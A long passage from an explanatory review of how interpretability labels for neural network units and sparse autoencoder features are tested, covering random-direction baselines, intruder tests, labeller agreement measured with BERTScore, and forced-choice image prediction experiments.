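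In the same experiment, sparse autoencoder features scored far better than random directions in the early layers of the network, although the advantage almost disappeared in the final layer. This difference shows that the method does not find a good label for every direction it is given.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) studied BERT's neurons without using top examples. For each of 924 neurons, they gradually adjusted an artificial input to raise the neuron's activation as high as they could. The average activation reached 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating real word. The artificial inputs didn't resemble real words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, whereas "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.67.

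Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not generally stand for words. This fits the earlier findings, but it is weaker evidence against labels than the gap between 42.5 and 1.3 suggests. BERT never receives these artificial inputs in normal use, and a label that describes a neuron's response to real text may be all a researcher needs. The comparison also used single words, while the annotators in the blind experiment read whole sentences.

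### Evidence from other networks

Researchers had compared neurons with random directions before the BERT experiment. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that individual neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, according to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

No later study appears to have repeated the full blind comparison with human annotators. Elhage and colleagues came closest when they examined 660 feed-forward neurons from language models of up to 64 layers. Some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable only if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

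About 35% of the neurons in ordinary networks passed. This figure isn't comparable to the 80% of BERT neurons in which both annotators found a pattern, because a pattern had to cover 80% of the examples here and only three in ten for BERT. Annotators still differed under the stricter rule, with one accepting about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%. When the researchers discussed this afterwards, it seemed that the stricter annotator had been less willing to ignore small activations.

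The 80% rule nearly eliminates coincidences. A property found in 30% of snippets would appear in 16 or more of 20 random snippets about five times in a million. The rule doesn't protect against clustering, because a random direction's top examples might all come from one topic and pass easily. Elhage and colleagues included no random directions among their neurons, so we don't know how many would have passed.

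Their ratings did differ between networks. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons passed when the network used an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Since the annotators didn't know which network they were rating, this is good evidence that a quick reading of top examples can detect something real. The researchers later became more pessimistic about using such readings as a measure, because a neuron that looks consistent at its strongest activations may respond to other things at weaker ones.

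A newer version of the random-direction control uses sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-2B, some normally and others with parts held at or near random values. A language model labelled 200 features of each kind from up to 15 top examples. Another instance of the model then read each label and judged whether the feature was active in each of 100 text sequences. Half of the sequences activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5.

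Features from the normal autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, and features whose output directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.88. The constrained features were still far from random, so their similar score doesn't repeat the BERT result. Their directions could move by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, trained without restriction.

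The version with random, fixed encoder weights is a closer match for the random directions in BERT. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. So random directions in a modern language model can still yield labels that predict well, but far less often than trained features do. Bolukbasi and colleagues might have found a similar gap if they had tested predictions, since it is much easier to find a theme shared by the top ten sentences than a label that works on new text.

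A random baseline can also show that an improvement is much smaller than it appears. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a new way of translating a network's internal directions into lists of tokens. The lists scored as more interpretable than those from an older method, but the scores also rose for randomly generated matrices. Most directions in the real network were no more interpretable than random ones, though a minority scored far higher.

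*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons into a formal test. The researcher scores an explanation of the real network, then applies the same method to B randomised versions and scores those explanations too. The p-value, which measures how surprising the real score would be if the network's computation were random, is

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high) / (1 + B)

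Random directions could serve as a baseline for a neuron label, as could the untrained networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Suppose a neuron's best pattern covers nine of its top ten sentences, and 5 of 33 random directions have patterns at least as strong. Then p is 6/34, or about 0.18, so a pattern this strong is not very unusual. With only 33 random directions, p can't fall below 1/34, or about 0.03, so testing thousands of neurons would require many more random directions.

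Another option is to change a unit's activation and see how the network's output changes. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), random features had uninterpretable effects on the output, even in late layers, where other features' effects were generally easier to interpret. This kind of test can distinguish a random direction from one the network uses, even if their top examples look equally convincing.

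## Spotting the example that does not belong

In the BERT experiment, an annotator who reported a pattern in ten random sentences had no way of finding out that she was wrong. In the intruder test, her answer can be checked. The experimenter takes a few of a unit's examples, adds one that doesn't activate the unit, shuffles them and asks her to pick out the intruder. She should be able to spot it if the other examples share something she can detect, but if she only imagined a theme, she will do no better than chance over many lists.

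Someone guessing at random picks the item that does not belong in a list of n about one time in n, so one correct answer is weak evidence, and raters need to see several lists for each unit. The last column below gives the number of correct answers out of ten that a guesser would reach less than 5% of the time.

| Items in the list, including the intruder | Chance level | Correct answers needed out of 10 |
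|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 5 |
| 11 | 9.1% | 4 |

The last row shows what Bolukbasi and colleagues would have had if they had added an intruder to each of their sets of ten sentences. Most experimenters use shorter lists. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), for example, online workers looked for the intruder among four pieces of text.

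### Topics and their top words

The test comes from research on topic models, programs that find themes in collections of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and people usually interpret a topic by reading its most probable words, much as they interpret a neuron by reading its top examples. Researchers mostly judged these models by statistical fit, meaning how much probability a model assigns to the words of documents it wasn't trained on. They assumed that the topics would also make sense to people.

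In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) checked this assumption by showing people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order. In their example, most people quickly spot "apple" as the intruder among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. Each intruder had a low probability in the topic being tested but a high probability in another topic, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare.

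They fitted three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight online workers completed each job of ten lists, for 7 to 15 cents. A topic's score was the share of workers who found its intruder.

The correlated topic model had the best statistical fit in most comparisons but the lowest human scores. More generally, human scores tended to fall as fit improved, though the differences in fit were small. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the correlated model gave each unseen word only about 4% more probability, on average, than its closest rival.

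The test may also have been harder for the correlated model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that, because this model is built to find topics that go together, an intruder may have come from a topic closely related to the one on the list. But the model also did worst in a second task, in which workers saw the start of a document and four topics and picked the topic that didn't belong.

Human tests are slow, so researchers soon replaced them with automatic scores based on how often a topic's top words occur together. These scores had matched human judgements on older models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found no systematic human evaluation in forty papers on newer, neural topic models. When they ran the human tests themselves, the automatic score indicated that one model was better than another in cases where people's answers did not.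 Language models now take the intruder test in place of people, and they could fail in the same way on kinds of units for which nobody has compared their answers with people's.

### Agreeing on the wrong intruder

One of the New York Times topics had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. A labeller reading those five words would probably have written "politics", and a second labeller would probably have agreed, even though that label fits only four of the five.

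*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) applied the test to single positions in two widely used word embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, and found many more shared mistakes. Each question contained the four words with the highest values at one position, plus an intruder. Three workers answered each of 300 questions per embedding. Their majority answer was right 23% of the time for GloVe and 26% for word2vec, compared with 20% for guessing.

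However, the workers agreed more often than they would have by guessing. All three chose the same word in 22% of the GloVe questions, compared with 4% for three people guessing independently. At least two chose the same word in 76% of the questions. Since the majority answer was right in only 23%, two or more workers must have agreed on a wrong word in at least 53%, compared with 42% for guessers. Several people found the same wrong words odd, for reasons that had little to do with the embedding. So raters can agree much more often than chance even when their accuracy is close to chance.

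The workers scored much higher, 68% and 75%, on the same embeddings after a kind of sparse autoencoder had rewritten them. This suggests that the material, not careless work, caused the low original scores. An earlier method for making embeddings sparse raised accuracy from 46% to 92%, according to the review *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025).

### Testing features without writing a label

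When the label of a sparse autoencoder feature scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the label is poor or the feature makes no sense to people. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by using the intruder test without a label. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the examples that activate it from those that don't, even if she can't describe the difference.

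The features came from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each list had five snippets of up to 32 tokens: four that activated the feature and an intruder that activated other features but not this one. The tokens that activated the feature were highlighted. The intruder had a similar number of randomly chosen tokens highlighted, because a snippet with no highlights would have been easy to pick out.

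Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups, called deciles. For each list, they picked one decile at random and drew all four genuine snippets from it, so the score covers the feature's whole range of activations and not only its top examples.

The human raters were the researchers themselves, who judged 105 features, usually with 10 to 20 lists for each. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The scores for single features are rough, because someone guessing at random would get at least three out of ten lists right about a third of the time. The average is more reliable, because it barely changed when the number of features nearly doubled. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported 65% for 56 features in an earlier version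 of the paper.

This result supports the practice of learning about features from examples. Raters with no stake in the method and no experience of reading features might well score lower, so a test with them would be more convincing.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, took the same test. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with the human scores across the 105 features (0.75 in another comparison in the paper, which used a different measure of correlation). On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. These last figures are imprecise because each person saw only three to five lists per feature in that set. They also show only that the raters ranked the features similarly, which two raters can do while choosing different snippets on the same list.

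People usually scored higher than Claude on the same feature. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The choice of model matters a lot, however. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged only 27%, and a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that most of the features were close to meaningless.

### Strong and weak activations

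Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but it stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it was above 75% even in the lowest deciles. So weak activations often have something in common too. But each list contained snippets from only one decile, so the weak activations may not share the same pattern as the strong ones.

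To compare strong activations with weak ones, Paulo and Belrose made lists of five snippets that all activated the feature, with one "intruder" from a different decile of activation strength. If strength made no difference to what a snippet was about, a model would pick the intruder about 20% of the time. When the intruder came from the lowest decile and the other four snippets from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Weak examples of these features therefore often look different from the top examples a labeller would see. They may be about something else or just be less clear cases of the same thing.

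When one strong snippet was mixed with four weak ones, the model correctly picked out the strong one only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong snippet was the clearest example of something the weak ones vaguely shared, so the model picked a weak one instead.

### Clues that have nothing to do with the concept

Raters can also find an intruder without noticing what the genuine examples share. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for clues that make this possible in a version of the test for Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of proteins. Each item was a stretch of protein 33 amino acids long, with some amino acids highlighted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge.

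When the intruder's highlights were placed at random, a simple rule that used only the highlights' positions found the intruder 80% of the time, because the genuine protein stretches were all centred on a highlighted amino acid and the intruder usually wasn't. When the intruder's highlights were copied from another of the feature's own examples, the rule's accuracy fell to 20%, which is chance. Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random tokens in their intruders. This may have helped their raters, who could have noticed highlights on unrelated words, but the 80% figure probably doesn't apply to text because it depended on how the protein stretches were centred.

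Even with the better highlights, the judge seemed to rely on a fairly shallow cue, which amino acids were highlighted. Over 5,640 lists, it found the intruder 34% of the time, while a rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found it 36% of the time. The judge reached the 50% pass mark on 17 of the 141 features, and the rule also reached it on 16 of those 17. In the 150 lists where the intruder and the genuine examples had the same most common highlighted amino acid, the judge's accuracy was 15%, no better than guessing.

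Jedryszek and Crook note that a feature that responds to one amino acid is still a real finding. But a biologist may want to know, for example, whether the feature responds only where that amino acid binds zinc, and a test with an easy intruder can't show this. Similarly, if four snippets all highlight the word "bank", a rater can reject a snippet about tennis without knowing whether the feature responds to rivers or to money.

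The choice of outsider also affects human raters' accuracy. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) reports a forced-choice test on groups of images in which accuracy fell from above 90% for most groups to between 55% and 75% when the outsider came from the most similar group.

### What passes and failures leave open

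An intruder test for Oikarinen and colleagues' pet unit could show three dogs, a cat and a tractor. Someone who thinks the unit responds to pets will pick the tractor, and so will someone who thinks it responds to animals, or to fur. All three pass, but at most one has the right label. Replacing the tractor with a bear would make the test more useful, because the person who thinks the unit responds to animals would have no reason to pick the bear.

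People who can spot the intruder may still name the group differently. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) used a program to group similar fragments of photographs. Thirty people found the intruder among six images 99% of the time. In a separate task, people described such groups in one word, and on average only 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These answers could both be right about the same images, but a picture of someone's back would fit only the first.

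Jedryszek and Crook had a language model describe the 17 features that passed their test and compared the descriptions with existing records about the proteins. The descriptions were right about the type of amino acid every time. The details they added about the amino acid's context, such as its role in the protein, were correct in only 11 of the 16 cases that could be checked.

A unit with more than one facet can also pass. Suppose half of a unit's examples show dog faces and half show cupcakes, and a rater sees four of them plus an intruder. In 12.5% of lists, all four come from the same facet and the intruder is obvious. In 37.5%, there are two of each, and the intruder is the only picture without a match. In the other 50%, three pictures match and the rater has to guess between the fourth and the intruder. The rater can therefore score 75%, which is higher than the average score for features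 in Paulo and Belrose's test. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a more direct check for topic models, in which people judge whether a set of words comes from one topic or a mixture of two.

A failure to spot the intruder is also ambiguous, because the rater may not know the concept. Chang and colleagues removed names of people and places from their documents after early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of a topic made up of "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", which is coherent to anyone who studies fungi. In *Word Equations* (2020), people found more intruders when they had a label as a hint, so some of the themes they missed without one were real.

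A language model can also fail to find the intruder because its answer is limited to too few tokens. Jedryszek and Crook first limited their judge to 16 tokens, and it found the intruder only 17% of the time for features known to respond to a single amino acid. With 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time.

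## Three descriptions of the same neuron: agreement between labellers

A person can spot an intruder without putting the pattern into words, and two annotators in the BERT experiment could agree that a set had a pattern while seeing different ones. To learn whether people give a unit the same label, researchers need several people to label it independently. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* provides such labels in MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 units from seven image networks. Four of the networks classify images, two generate them, and one learned from images without human labels.

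The labellers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had passed a short test in which they picked the best description for each of two units. A worker earned 8 cents for describing a unit's top 15 images in one sentence, which took about 30 seconds.

The instructions on the form were to summarise everything in the highlighted regions, which "might show several different things". This suits polysemantic units because it doesn't push workers towards a single theme. But the paper also describes the task as saying what the regions have in common, which is a different task. For one unit, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first listed what was in the pictures and the second named something they shared, so both answers fit the task as described.

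### What BERTScore measures

The paper measures agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts instead of counting the words they share. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows that when sentences are compared with "people like foreign cars", two older measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is closer in meaning.

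A language model first turns every token in both texts into an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each token in one text, the program finds the most similar token in the other. The average similarity over the tokens of the reference text is called recall (R), and the average over the tokens of the text being scored is called precision (P). The score combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

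In theory F can be anything from −1 to 1, but even unrelated texts get high scores because their embeddings point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional rescaling. They compute the average score b for a million pairs of random sentences, and then

F′ = (F − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, two random sentences score 0 on average. In an example from the documentation for CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13*, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.83.

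The MILAN paper doesn't state its settings, but its scores are almost certainly rescaled. Agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, far below what random sentences score without rescaling. With b at 0.83, the raw scores would be 0.86 to 0.88.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks* (2024) compared the labels from two automatic methods with the known class names of a network's output units. It reported BERTScores of 0.821 and 0.829, which appear to be raw scores. Two random sentences would score about as high. The comparison isn't exact, because class names are much shorter than sentences and may have a different baseline.

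So a BERTScore of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the workers agreed, and 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of a label was right. Two labels can also score highly when one omits something the other includes. Suppose one label has the tokens "plaid", "shirts" and "trees", and another has only "plaid" and "shirts". If matching words have a similarity of 1 and the closest match for "trees" has 0.82, precision is 1, recall is 0.94 and F is about 0.97. After rescaling, the score is 0.82, three times the highest average agreement between workers.

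Small differences in score can also be hard to interpret. *DeViL* (2023) compared three labelling systems on MILANNOTATIONS, and their average BERTScores were 0.362, 0.381 and 0.382. The last two were almost tied, but they scored 25.1 and 33.7 on a measure based on shared phrases.

### Does a program agree with people more than people do?

The table shows the average agreement for each network. For the four networks where the paper made the comparison, it also shows how well labels from two programs, MILAN and NetDissect, matched the workers' descriptions. MILAN writes a phrase, while NetDissect picks a concept from a fixed list.

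| Network | Training images | Workers with each other | MILAN with workers | NetDissect with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 0.26 | – | – |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 0.24 | – | – |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.23 | – | – |

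MILAN's descriptions seem to match the workers' descriptions better than the workers' descriptions match each other. On the two ResNets, even NetDissect's do. This doesn't show that the programs' descriptions fit the units better than the workers' do.

One possible reason is that BERTScore can take several reference texts and return the score for the closest one, according to the release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages. Suppose a program's label scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 against three workers' descriptions. The average is 0.25, but the closest match is 0.45. If programs were scored against the closest description and workers against each other in pairs, the two columns aren't comparable. The paper doesn't specify which method was used.

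MILAN may also benefit from giving generic descriptions. It learned from the workers' descriptions, but its labels average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. A typical description can be closer to each of three people's descriptions than those are to one another, just as the centre of a triangle is closer to each corner than the corners are to one another.

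*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks* found an extreme case of this. Giving every unit the label "depictions" matched MILANNOTATIONS better than the labels from any method it tested. The paper attributes this to noise and disagreement among the workers, and concludes that the dataset is an unreliable standard for comparing methods. That seems right for comparisons based on text similarity, but the similarity measure is partly at fault, since a useful measure shouldn't reward a label that fits any picture. Three workers can also each write a good description and still get low agreement scores.

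### Four kinds of disagreement

The MILAN paper prints workers' descriptions of 12 units. That is too few units to show how common each kind of disagreement is, but the descriptions include at least four kinds. The last column of the table gives an example of an image that could help decide between the two descriptions.

| What differs | Two workers' descriptions of one unit | Image that could decide |
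|---|---|---|
| Words | "objects that are in pairs" / "two of the same object next to each other" | Hardly any |
| Level of generality | "the legs of animals" / "upper portion of animal legs" | A close-up of hooves |
| Property | "items with many thin lines in a row" / "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" | A comb |
| Facet | "stripes and plaid shirts" / "plaid shirts, trees, bushes" | A leafy bush |

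The two descriptions of the paired objects differ in wording, but someone using either one would make nearly the same predictions about new images, so the difference doesn't matter for the unit's meaning.

How general a label is matters when we want to know where the unit stops responding. If the unit doesn't respond to hooves, "the legs of animals" is too broad. The top 15 images may not show whether it does, for the same reasons that make "animal" and "pet" hard to tell apart.

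Disagreement about the property is more serious, because the descriptions may all fit the whole list yet predict different responses to other images. A comb, for example, fits a description of thin lines but not one of lines radiating from a point. The third worker described the same unit as "whiskers of animals and flowers", which names objects instead of a pattern and gives no reason to expect a response to a comb or to the spokes of a wheel.

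When workers mention different facets, they may all be partly right. For the plaid-shirt unit, only two of the three workers mentioned trees. In such cases, combining the descriptions is better than choosing one. Suppose each worker has a 60% chance of noticing a facet, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three notices it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the label includes only what at least two workers mention, the chance falls to 65%. But combining everything also keeps every theme that only one worker imagined.

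These kinds can overlap. "Brown snakes" may be one facet of the unit whose other labels mention chains and poles, or it may be too narrow a description of long, thin objects. If the unit also responds to drinking straws and shoelaces, it may have a single meaning that only one of the three workers noticed. So the descriptions alone can't show whether this unit is polysemantic. A case like MILAN's missed cupcakes is easier, because dog faces and cupcakes have no such obvious link.

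### Rating a label that someone else wrote

People agree more readily when they judge a supplied label than when they write their own. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks* showed workers the top ten images for each of 1,000 units, along with labels from four programs. Three workers per unit rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5. The programs' average ratings ranged from 3.1 to 4.2 across the two networks tested. But when workers had to choose the best label, they chose the most popular program's label only 51% of the time on one network and 55% on the other. Many workers must have seen some merit in labels they didn't choose.

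Even careful people can agree less when they write labels than when they rate them, because two people can accept the same label without both choosing it. If a list has four equally good labels and two people each write one of them at random, they will write the same label only 25% of the time. If they are instead asked to rate any one of the four, they will both accept it every time.

In a study by Liu and colleagues, two researchers working blind judged how plausible it was that a sparse autoencoder feature linked a given kind of input to a given effect on the model's output. They agreed strongly, giving the same pass or fail verdict on 37 of 40 features (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.83.

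The same two people agreed less when they had to classify the link than when they only had to approve it. They chose whether the input and output had the same meaning, different but related meanings, or no clear connection. Their choices matched on 28 of the 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.58. This still isn't free labelling, since they had only three options.

The two raters probably found it easier to agree on plausibility because both had experience with sparse autoencoders and the sample deliberately included features with low, middling and high automatic scores. A mixture of good and bad explanations is easier to agree about than 40 borderline ones.

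People can disagree even when the label is supplied. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), online workers judged whether a label's concept was present in each of a series of images. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.27 for labels of units in a ResNet and 0.19 for those in a vision transformer, another type of image network. Some labels, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were hard to apply to any image. But even in a trial on ten units with known concepts, the workers reached only 0.40, while three of the paper's authors reached 0.77. Care and expertise make a difference, so some of the disagreement in MILANNOTATIONS may also come from haste.

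### High agreement, low accuracy

Even the agreement between Liu and colleagues' two experts can't show how often they were right. Treat each verdict as a judgement of whether an explanation is true. If both raters have the same accuracy a and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 92.5% implies an accuracy of about 96% if the raters do better than guessing and make mistakes independently. Raters who look at the same evidence are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so their accuracy may be lower.

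Suppose the evidence misleads both raters on 30% of the features, so they both give the same wrong verdict. To reach 92.5% agreement overall, they need to agree on only 89% of the rest, which independent raters would do if each were 94% accurate. Their accuracy across all the features would then be 0.7 × 0.94, or about 66%. The same agreement rate is therefore compatible with an accuracy of 96% or 66%, depending on how many mistakes the raters share.

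The 30% figure is invented. Liu and colleagues also tested their descriptions of inputs by checking whether new text activated the features. If all the raters read the same list of top examples, adding more raters won't remove the mistakes they share.

### The same label for many units

If every labeller called every unit "depictions", they would agree perfectly and learn nothing about how the units differ. A milder version of this problem affects labels by experts. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that Marks and colleagues had written for sparse autoencoder features in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. (The paper's counts for the two models add up to about 25 more than 722, and it doesn't explain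 the difference.)

The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. These came from 18 layers and four types of component, so they can't all be the same unit. The annotators sometimes noted differences that the label left out. For example, one feature responded to plural nouns in algebra and another to plural nouns in several languages.

McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Identifying a feature picked at random from 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits, and its label supplies 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

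Some of this repetition is harmless. A network may represent plural nouns in several layers, in which case the repeated label correctly reflects the network. The annotators had also concentrated on features with related meanings, particularly in Gemma, so a random sample might have more varied labels. McCann expects language models to repeat labels at least as often as these experts did, but didn't measure this.

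As a remedy, McCann proposes testing whether a judge can use a label to tell a feature apart from its closest neighbours. The judge would read the label and two texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and decide which text fits the label better. If both features respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" would score about 50%, the same as guessing. A more specific label, such as "plural nouns in algebra", should do better if it is accurate. McCann has not yet run this test.

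## Predicting which image activates a unit: accuracy and stated confidence

The judge in McCann's proposed test would read a label and choose between two texts. Since 2020, researchers have run a similar forced-choice test on image networks, in which people see a unit's exemplars instead of a label and choose which of two new images activates the unit more. People do very well when the two images come from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, and much worse when the difference is subtler.

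### Choosing between extreme images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants predicted which photographs would strongly activate channels of Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. For each channel, they saw nine photographs with very high activations and nine with very low ones, and had to pick which of two more photographs also activated the channel strongly. They rated their confidence in each choice from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident), then saw the right answer.

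To find out how well people could do at best, the researchers made the two middle photographs extreme as well. Out of 50,000 photographs, one was among the 20 with the lowest activations and the other was among the 110 with the highest. The low ones had negative activations, because the researchers measured activations before the step that sets negative totals to zero.

Ten people who already knew about this type of network judged 45 channels each. They were right 92% of the time with examples and did little better than guessing without them. A labeller who had only imagined a theme in the examples would also score about 50%, so this result is the strongest evidence for learning about units from examples.

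The researchers included the photographs only as a baseline for synthetic images, also called feature visualizations. A program makes these images by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. The synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, but people who saw them were right only 82% of the time.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the two images in the middle were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, which seems fair. A more serious limit is that the correct answer ranked close behind the exemplars. The test therefore shows that people can recognise more of the same list, but it gives little evidence about the thousands of images that activate the unit moderately.

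The comparison with 50% also doesn't show whether these channels are easier to predict than random directions. In the BERT experiment, random directions had themes as often as neurons did, so people might have predicted a random direction's extreme images just as well. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a design that could help to settle this. People see a cluster of 24 images from one end of a channel's range and choose which of two other clusters matches it, and one of the networks is untrained.

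### Who the participants were and which units they saw

A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people who were told only that a computer program had "favorite images". Compared with the first experiment, accuracy was almost the same with photographs (91%) but ten points lower with synthetic images (72%).

Experts and lay people did about equally well. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest difference, but people clearly don't need to understand neural networks to do this task. They mostly need to see which pictures go together.

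Researchers often publish examples of units that they chose because they looked clear, so Borowski and colleagues also compared nine hand-picked channels with 36 random ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for photographs and synthetic images. Accuracy with photographs was 92%, which left little room for improvement, so this comparison can't rule out a larger advantage on a harder task.

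Accuracy still varied a lot between channels. All ten participants chose correctly on some, such as those that contrasted dogs with humans or round shapes with angular ones. On the hardest channel for photographs, only four did. The researchers say they were often surprised when participants picked the right image, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it. As in the intruder test, people can get the answer right without anyone being able to write a convincing label.

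### More examples, and examples of the opposite

The second experiment also varied how many images people saw and which kind. Showing more images tended to help, as did showing images from the low end of the activation range as well as the high end. People were right 73% of the time with a single highly activating photograph and 91% of the time with nine photographs from each end. With synthetic images, the increase was smaller, from about 64% to 72%.

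One example isn't enough to show what a unit responds to. A photograph of a bird on a branch could activate the unit because of the bird, its feathers, the branch or the blurred leaves behind it. If the next eight photographs that activate the unit have no branches, the branch is an unlikely explanation.

Images from the low end also let participants answer by elimination. A participant who can tell that one of the two choices belongs with the images on the left can pick the other without knowing what the images on the right have in common. If she can do this in 80% of trials and guesses in the rest, she will be right 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is close to the actual result. Some participants said they relied on this strategy.

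*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a later version of the task. The low-end images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, and one of the two choices shows corn, so the answer must be the other, even though it is hard to say what the high-end images share. The paper includes a control that replaces the high-end images with ones that carry little or no information about the unit. If the task measured only whether people understood what activates the unit, they would score 50% on this control.

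In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 participants saw images that strongly activated a feature and struggled to identify the image that activated it least. The least activating images therefore supply information that an ordinary list of top examples leaves out. This gives some support to showing labellers what a unit doesn't respond to, an idea suggested by the DAX and MED version of Wason's task.

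However, the most negative images may be the wrong ones to show. Once the network sets negative totals to zero, a strongly negative total has the same effect on the next layer as a slightly negative one. A label such as "dogs as opposed to corn" may then describe a contrast that the rest of the network hardly uses. Ordinary inactive images that resemble the exemplars would better show where the unit stops responding.

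### Covering part of the image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the picture. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

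The researchers analysed answers from the 250 of 323 online workers who passed their checks, with 50 in each of five groups. One group saw no example images. The other four saw nine highly activating images: photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that mattered most for the unit's activation. Each person answered 18 questions, one for each unit.

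Without exemplars, accuracy was 60%. With exemplars of any kind, it was 66% or 67%.

| Test | Participants | Photographs as exemplars | Synthetic images | No exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme images, first laboratory experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| Extreme images, second laboratory experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% | Not tested |
| Extreme images, online | 260 | 84% | 65% | Not tested |
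| Same image with different parts covered, online | 250 | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task (third row) to check whether online workers would give sensible answers. The workers were less accurate than the laboratory participants, but they again did much better with photographs than with synthetic images. So the move online explains only a small part of the fall from 92% to about 67%.

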